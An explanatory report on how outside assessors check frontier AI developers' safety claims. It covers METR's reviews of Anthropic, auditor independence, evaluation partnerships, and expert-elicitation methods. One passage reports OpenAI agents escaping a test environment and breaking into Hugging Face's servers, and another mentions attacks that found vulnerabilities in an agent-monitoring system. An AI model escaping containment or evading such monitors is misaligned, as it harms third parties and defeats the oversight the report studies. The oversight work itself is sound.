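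METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

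Access to unreleased models made a difference here. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included, which no outside reviewer working from published documents could have discovered.

A reviewer working inside the company still depends on the company. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

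#### What the August report left out

METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

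The public sentence was accurate if the true factor was 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor should closely examine any published figure that falls just on the safe side of a limit, and ask to see the uncertainty around it.

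### Wording a conclusion when evidence is missing

An assessor's report should distinguish between confidential evidence the assessor has read and evidence the developer withheld from them. An assessor who has read confidential evidence can still reach a conclusion, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgment. If the developer withheld the evidence, the assessor has no basis for an opinion on anything that depends on it, and should say so.

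METR's reviews contain good models for the first situation. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone, and then named the other evidence that persuaded it. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the nonpublic material METR used, including five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents used inside four companies, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

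When an assessor relies on hidden evidence, readers will guess which way it points unless they are told. Mowshowitz took the November redactions to imply that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, but METR wrote more cautiously that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An assessor can prevent some of this guessing by stating whether the hidden evidence made them more or less confident than the public evidence alone would have.

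For the invented shutdown drill, a conclusion might read:

> We think staff would likely take the system offline within seven days. We base this mainly on the logs of four drills, which we read in full but may not publish. They made us more confident, and the public report alone would not have persuaded us. The developer did not let us interview the night shift, so we have no opinion on shutdowns at night. The developer read a draft and corrected two dates, but could not veto our conclusions.

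An assessor should avoid writing "We found no evidence that staff would hesitate," because that would be equally true if the assessor had never been allowed to look for any.

### Naming the type of assessment and the level of assurance

The word "review" can cover a morning spent with a PDF or three months in the developer's offices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier AI developers, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment:

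- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun its tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or review the whole argument from evidence to conclusion.
- Robustness means examining the same safety claims by different methods, such as the assessor's own tests or a structured attempt to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example to design a test in biology.

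The DeepMind review was mostly confirmation, of the kind the Forum calls a holistic review. The Forum warns that such reviews depend on the reviewer's expertise, and that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it performs under stress. Replication has a different weakness, because faithfully rerunning a badly designed test will reproduce the wrong answer.

Supplementation raises the conflict that Froome described in the defense sector. A biologist who designs a test for the developer has supplied part of the safety case and should not later assess that part. A company that reports "third-party assessment" without naming the function could be describing this kind of help. The Forum says its categories describe what its members do or are considering and are not a standard that anyone must meet.

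Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. At lower levels, the auditor depends more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the company's wider systems, processes and risks.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
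|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Stronger verification than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
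| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, including internal data, staff interviews and a question about the company as a whole. But it covered only one subject, and an assessment falls far short of AAL-4 if the developer can drop a check halfway through. Until AAL-4, the top level, is feasible, every favorable conclusion about a frontier developer rests on the assumption that the developer did not seriously mislead the auditor. The report should state that assumption because readers may not think of it.

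### Whether companies act on findings

The best evidence on what happens afterwards comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

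The team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company attributed it to the finding. The study documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

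These figures do not show that companies ignored 86 percent of serious findings. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, especially if the announcement would reveal the weakness, or without crediting the evaluator. The definition also excludes some useful responses. For example, after criticizing the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Improving the argument in this way would not count on its own, because it does not add a safeguard.

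If a developer fixes a problem without saying so, outsiders and the next assessor cannot tell that it was fixed. British nuclear operators have to tell the regulator when they reject their safety committee's advice, and rail developers have to document each disagreement with their assessor. An AI assessor can ask for a similar contract term that requires the developer to reply in writing to every serious finding by a fixed date, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. The assessor should then check that any change was made and works, and publish the finding as open if no reply arrives.

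## Checking whether an assessor is independent

An assessor who demands a written reply to every finding, and publishes the findings that go unanswered, will annoy some developers. If those developers also decide who sees the next model, the assessor has a reason to write fewer or milder findings. Capture is the drift of an assessor's judgment toward the developer's interests. It rarely requires a bribe and more often happens through small decisions, each of which the assessor could defend.

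METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report*, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the review and some judgment calls. It let any company drop out silently before approving the release of nonpublic information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author cuts weak claims. But an assessor who cuts weak claims only when they are unflattering will produce a slanted report, even if every sentence in it is true.

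### Five questions

An assessor can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask about each separately:

1. Who chooses the assessor, pays them and can dismiss them? An assessor who hopes for another contract may read an ambiguous test log generously without writing anything they think is false. Outside funding does not remove this pressure if the developer still does the choosing.
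2. Who controls access and publication? A developer can steer an assessment by supplying some documents quickly and others slowly. If it can also cut passages from the report, the assessor may stop writing the kind of passage that gets cut.
3. What shares, job prospects and friendships link the two sides? A shareholder loses money if a launch slips. Someone who might apply for a job at the company next year has a reason to seem reasonable, and most people give a friend's explanation the benefit of the doubt.
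4. Do both sides share the same assumptions? People who learned the subject together can overlook the same hazard under no pressure at all.
5. What law stands behind the assessor? If the developer can end the arrangement whenever it likes, every awkward question carries a risk. A legal right to see documents, or protection against retaliation, reduces that risk.

A bad answer to one question doesn't make the assessment wrong. It shows a reader where to look harder.

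### Auditors who believe their own bias

Auditors can apparently favor a client without realizing it, but many rules on conflicts of interest assume that the auditor knows the truth and might be tempted to hide it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students read identical information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did. The gap remained when the researchers asked for private estimates of what impartial experts would say and offered a reward for accuracy. Auditors who were only shading their reports to please a client would have dropped the bias once accuracy was rewarded, so these auditors apparently believed their valuations.

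In another experiment, professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 percent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though the company was fictional and could not pay or dismiss them.

Both experiments were exercises on paper. Real auditors face lawsuits and regulators, which push them toward caution, but they also have real clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field trial that partly tested whether better incentives can overcome auditors' ties to their clients.

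### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court that set up this system required audit teams to be recertified every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

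The safeguards failed. Plants chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator barely looked at the reports because it thought they were worthless. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit would have cost more than that at most of these plants, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial ran for two years, in collaboration with the regulator, and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly put half the plants in each region under new rules, which changed four things:

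- Choice: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Pay: the auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Back-checks: a separate technical agency repeated a random sample of the measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of a check, but the visits were unannounced.
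- Accuracy: from the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

The agencies also checked a random sample of plants under the old rules, where 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention.

Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a reduction of 80 percent. Their readings closed 50 to 70 percent of the gap between the old-style reports and the back-checks. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems. The new rules had therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants also cut their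 pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. They have weaker, nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

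One obstacle to applying these reforms to AI is that a second team can remeasure a factory's emissions but not the probability of a catastrophe. A second team can still rerun a test, reread interview notes, or check whether a log supports the sentence that cites it. The Gujarat auditors also seem to have made up readings, whereas the bias in the accounting experiments was sincere. Reforms that stop assessors from making up results might do less to reduce bias that comes from sympathy.

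### Anthropic and METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic later published its criteria for these evaluators. Evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

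In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it won't, at least with METR as the evaluator. The five questions help separate the stronger objections from the weaker ones.

#### Choice and money

Anthropic chose METR and, as Gyges points out, can remove it. METR gets most of its funding from donations rather than from companies, and it refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Gyges objects that the companies also give METR free tokens for using their models, which could be worth millions because tokens are the companies' main product. METR has to run a model to evaluate it, so some free use is unavoidable. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and that part looks like a subsidy.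 METR could answer the objection by publishing what the tokens are worth and what share goes to assessments.

Gyges also points out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organization that METR split off from, and a RAND program that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR has other donors, and its *Updates* report about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. The links to Anthropic are worth disclosing, but they probably matter less than METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies, which METR says has affected its work.

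#### Access and publication

For its November assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is clearly better than an arrangement that lets a company withdraw without anyone knowing.

METR's team works inside Anthropic on the company's equipment, which creates a new privacy problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from the company, because without it outsiders cannot fully trust their independence or their results. A company that could see which files an evaluator opened would learn which risks the evaluator was examining, whereas rail assessors can keep this private. An embedded assessor's contract should state who can see their notes, searches and messages.

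#### Friends and shared beliefs

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under financial auditing standards. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps, but readers still can't tell how much a friendship changed a conclusion. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would be cheap, and METR has little reason to refuse.

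METR and Anthropic also agree that people could lose control of advanced AI. This shared belief may make METR a stricter judge of that risk than an outsider who finds the idea far-fetched, but the belief offers less protection against hazards that both organizations consider secondary. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly built assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people.

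#### Legal powers

Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisor. METR once said, in a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. Although METR has far more access now than it did then, it has no more legal power.

Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement a fig leaf. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a fully captured assessor would have left that finding out. A single disagreement is limited evidence, though, because readers see only the criticisms METR decided to make.

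Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. This is mainly a problem of capacity, but it affects independence too, because a small team has to rely on the company to tell it where to look.

### Accenture as an evaluator

Anthropic's other large evaluation partner, the consulting firm Accenture, raises more familiar problems. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better.

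More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18, the same day as the Accenture announcement. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies, so it does not seem to meet the last condition.

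In the financial sector, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

### Whether staff will talk to an assessor

An assessor inside a company learns a lot from talking with employees. If employees think an honest answer could get them fired, they will answer narrowly, and the assessor may never find out what they left out.

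On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

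The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

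The published facts don't settle who is right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to improve safety, so both accounts may be partly true. Either way, anyone at OpenAI who has read that a colleague may have lost their job over contact with METR, without learning what contact was allowed, has a reason to say less. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

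METR still published critical findings about OpenAI afterwards. On October 22, it reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That work relied on technical tests. If staff became cautious, it would do more harm to an assessment that relies on interviews.

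The law gives employees little help with this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. Before starting work, an assessor should therefore have the company state in writing what employees may tell the assessor and send that statement to all staff. The assessor should also interview employees without their managers present and report how many declined to talk.

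### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence or precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The company no longer pays its own assessor | Part of the Gujarat package | Companies may control the pool together |
| Assignment by a third party | The company cannot shop for a lenient assessor | Part of the Gujarat package | There must be enough qualified assessors to assign |
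| Rotation | Friendships and reliance on one client have less time to grow | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | Each new assessor has to learn the company's systems |
| Back-checks | A careless or slanted assessment may come to light | Part of the Gujarat package | They work only on findings that someone can repeat |
| Right to publish | The company cannot bury the conclusion | METR published its disagreement with Anthropic | Assessors may still censor themselves |
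| Legal duty | The company cannot opt out | Bank supervision | A law can require an assessment without making it a good one |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society, and rotate assessors after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

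The contributions look affordable. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, several times the largest contribution in this proposal. Control of the fund is the harder problem, because the companies would all benefit if it favored lenient assessors. Outsiders should therefore hold most of the votes on who gets the work. Until such a fund exists, a company could let a university or a government institute choose its assessor from a list of qualified candidates.

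Back-checks could start sooner, since they need only a second team and some of the first team's records. Duflo and colleagues also cite a theoretical proposal for testing an inspector by secretly changing something and seeing whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a third party might insert an error into a test log before the assessor reads it, and remove it afterwards. The assessor would have to agree in advance to occasional tests like this. Missing one planted error would prove little, but missing most of them would give others good reason to doubt the assessor's other findings.

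Taking the choice of assessor away from the company seems the most valuable of these remedies. An assessor the company cannot drop has less to fear from publishing a bad finding, even if the company pays. Rotation is the weakest on its own, since Gujarat had it all along.

### What the law requires

Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessment in some situations. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, but it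 must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code does little to address the first of the five questions, because the company still appoints the evaluator. It does more about the fifth, since signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who responsibly test released models and publish what they find. The AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do the work, which is closer to Amodei's bank supervisor.

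American measures require less. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they can comply by reporting that they used none. At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Anthropic's account, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by using an assessor that it chose, paid and could dismiss. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) surveys further ideas from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry.

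Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is a good one. The United States answered it for financial auditors in 2002, after Enron, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favor of it.

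### Independence against expertise

Few people can find the flaws in a frontier safety case, and most of them have worked for an AI company, hope to, or know people who do. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave assessors who are free to criticize but may not know what to look for. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's new access, saying that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

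Readers learn of a flaw only if the assessor notices it and then reports it:

P(readers learn of the flaw) = P(assessor notices it) × P(assessor reports it, having noticed)

Suppose a well-connected expert would notice a certain flaw 80 percent of the time and report it in 70 percent of those cases. Readers would then learn of the flaw 56 percent of the time. An unconnected outsider who always reports what they find, but would notice the flaw only 40 percent of the time, would inform readers less often. These numbers are invented, and the outsider would do better if the expert reported the flaw in only 40 percent of the cases where they noticed it, because readers would then learn of it from the expert 32 percent of the time.

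The example also suggests putting effort into raising the reporting rate. A right to publish, a protected channel for complaints and occasional back-checks could do that within months, while training more experts takes years.

Under a strict ban on company money, only groups with generous donors could afford to do assessments, and donors have interests too. Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates frontier models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Payment is less worrying when the amount is fixed in advance and someone other than the company picks who receives it.

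A developer can also divide the work. Experts with disclosed connections could examine the model and its safety case, and a second body with no such ties, such as an accounting firm, could check how the experts did their work. That body would not need to understand scheming. It could review the experts' conflicts of interest, compare the final report with earlier drafts, and ask why any critical passages were removed.

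## Choosing the experts and writing the questions

Before anyone gives an estimate, a developer can bias an expert panel by whom it invites and how it words the questions. The developer should write the questions before choosing the experts, because the questions determine whose knowledge it needs.

### From a vague claim to a question

Two experts who agree on every fact could still disagree about a safety case's claim that "the model gives attackers no meaningful help", because one might take "attackers" to mean teenagers and the other intelligence agencies. *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), from the EU's food safety authority, EFSA, calls for questions about quantities that somebody could in principle observe, in terms the experts use at work. In its worked example on bacteria in imported food, the organizers ask how contaminated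 a shipment would be when it reaches the end user, because people who handle food think in contamination levels rather than growth rates.

For the attackers, the question might become:

> Consider 1,000 attempts during 2027 to break into the networks of US hospitals with at least 200 beds. In each attempt, a team of three people with two years' experience of professional penetration testing and no inside access can use the new model, with the safeguards it has at launch. In how many attempts would the team gain administrator control within thirty days?

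This fixes the event (administrator control within thirty days), the population, the period and the condition (access to the new model). The panel then answers again for teams that have every tool except the new model. The difference between the two answers is the help the model gives. The decision-maker, not the panel, should settle how much help counts as "meaningful" before seeing any answers.

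The choice of comparison can change the result. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) compare a world with AI-assisted attacks to one in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. That suits a study of how much AI adds to cyber risk overall, but for a release decision, the natural comparison is with the models attackers can already get. However, if each new model helps attackers only slightly more than the last, every release will look harmless while the total risk grows, so the developer should ask for both comparisons.

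Questions can be ambiguous even after careful review. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous. EFSA recommends a dry run in which a few experts who will not join the panel say whether they could answer each question, without giving their answers.

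### Splitting a question into parts

Few people know enough to answer the hospital question as a whole. An analyst can split it into steps that different experts understand. The team has to get a foothold on the network, spread from there, and then take control:

P(control) = P(foothold) × P(spread, given a foothold) × P(control, given that the team has spread)

Murray and colleagues used this method for ransomware attacks on small businesses. They then calculated an expected annual loss by multiplying the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage per successful attack.

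An expert who overlooks the word "given" can make the final estimate far too low. Suppose half the teams are skilled enough to succeed at all three steps and the other half fail at all of them. The true chance of control is 50 percent, but an expert who ignores the conditions will put each step at 50 percent, and the product is 12.5 percent.

Splitting can add error in other ways:

- A shared bias compounds. Experts who overstate each of five steps by a fifth will overstate the result about 2.5 times.
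- The formula leaves out routes that skip a step, such as an attack through a supplier that already has administrator control.
- The split itself can change people's judgment. In a 1978 study of fault trees, which are diagrams of what can go wrong, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people gave a category of faults more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one.
- Long lists of questions wear people out. Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single scenario. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline figure and gave an answer three times lower, as if AI made attackers worse.

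Splitting a question into parts is worthwhile when the experts know the parts better than the whole. To keep the list of questions short, EFSA has the analyst set each quantity to a low and then a high plausible value while holding the others fixed, and send the panel only the quantities that change the result most. The panel should also answer the original question. If its answer is 20 percent and the parts multiply to 2 percent, someone has probably missed a dependency between the parts or a route to the outcome.

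### Finding the experts

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, few experts know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. The panel must therefore combine people who each know part of the answer. EFSA suggests a grid with kinds of knowledge as rows and kinds of employer as columns, to make gaps easy to see. For the hospital question, a panel of ten might include three penetration testers, three people who defend hospital networks, three who measure what AI models can do, and one forecaster with a scored record.

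To fill the grid, EFSA starts with publications and professional registers, then asks the people it finds to suggest others. It also asks them for "counter-experts", who are known to hold opposing views, because people might otherwise suggest only their friends. In EFSA's example, each organization can send only one person.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) required its 272 experts to have either two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. That rule is reasonable for a broad survey. A panel on a narrow question, such as one about hospital networks, needs a more specific test, because a policy analyst could meet this one without knowing anything about the subject.

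#### How many to invite

Ten people are usually enough. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did about as well as all 58 people who finished. An average improves as more people join because their individual errors partly cancel, but the errors they share remain. If each expert's error has the same variance, and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, then:

variance of the average of *n* experts = variance of one expert × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

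If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten experts' estimates makes the typical error 39 percent smaller than a single expert's, and averaging 58 makes it 44 percent smaller. Adding one person with a different background, whose errors are less like everyone else's, will often improve the average more than adding another ten people from the same field.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, advises recruiting 10 to 20 people, although it says that groups improve only slightly beyond 6 to 12. Nearly a quarter of the reef participants withdrew after the first round, so the developer should recruit a few more people than it needs. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit nine. The developer should report how many people refused and why, since those bound by confidentiality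 agreements may know the most.

Language models can also act as panelists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that panels of them gave accurate and calibrated estimates on three benchmarks. But extra copies of one model add little diversity. When Murray and colleagues gave one model five expert "personas", its answers varied less than those of the human experts, so five personas of one model should probably count as one expert.

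#### Recording interests

Before the first estimate, each panelist should declare their employer, shareholdings, funding, any part in building the system, and any public position on the question. The financial rules for independent assessors would be too strict here, because insiders may be the only people who know some of the answers. The analyst can include insiders and report how the result changes without them. EFSA's procedure is to publish the experts' names and affiliations but label their estimates "expert 1", "expert 2" and so on, with the full record open to peer reviewers. The labels make it harder for an employer to punish an expert for an unwelcome answer.

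### Why reputation is a poor guide

One way to choose among candidates is to ask who the best experts are. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this approach in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology. Participants predicted how well they and their colleagues would do, then answered factual questions from their field. Their self-ratings correlated closely (0.85) with their colleagues' ratings of them, even though in some workshops the colleagues had heard only a one-minute introduction to each person.

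The ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. Their correlation with the size of people's errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.22 across the workshops. A negative correlation means that highly rated people tended to be more accurate. Most of the correlations were negative, but none was statistically significant. Reputation may therefore predict accuracy slightly, but the groups of 13 to 25 people were too small to confirm it.

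In the reef study, too, neither years of experience nor self-rating predicted accuracy, and the most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not people whom others had recommended. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the women who took part were better calibrated on average. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a study of forecasts about whether research findings would hold up, skill with statistics moderately predicted accuracy, but education, publications and experience did not.

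These studies compared people who already knew something about the subject, so they do not show that someone without that knowledge would do as well. Credentials help identify who can understand the question, but they are a poor guide to whose estimates to trust, so panels need seed questions.

### What 5, 50 and 95 percent commit an expert to

Analysts often ask for three numbers, called quantiles. Suppose an expert answers the hospital question with 20, 80 and 300 successes in 1,000 attempts:

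- The 5 percent quantile, 20, means the expert sees a one in twenty chance that the true number is lower.
- The 50 percent quantile, 80, means the expert thinks the truth is equally likely to lie above or below it.
- The 95 percent quantile, 300, means the expert sees a one in twenty chance that the true number is higher.

If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 such questions, the true value should fall below the lowest number about once, between the lowest and middle numbers about nine times, between the middle and highest numbers about nine times, and above the highest number about once. The middle number is the expert's median, which can differ from both the most likely value and the average. In this example, the range extends much further above 80 than below it, so the expert's average is probably higher than 80. An analyst who multiplies 80 by a cost per attack will probably underestimate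 the expected loss.

Hemming and colleagues' guide uses a different format for people who find quantiles awkward. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then their confidence that the truth lies in the range. The analyst rescales every range to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 80, a low of 40 and 60 percent confidence, the low end of their 90 percent range is 80 − (80 − 40) × 90/60 = 20. The format does not define the best guess or specify how the remaining probability is split between values below and above the range, so the analyst has to make assumptions to turn the answers into quantiles.

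### Biases in individual judgment

**Overconfidence** makes experts' ranges too narrow. In the first round of the reef study, ranges meant to contain the true value 80 percent of the time did so 69 percent of the time, even though participants stated their own confidence, which reduces the problem. After discussion and a second estimate, the typical group's ranges contained the true value 77 percent of the time. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts on 33 panels were statistically accurate.

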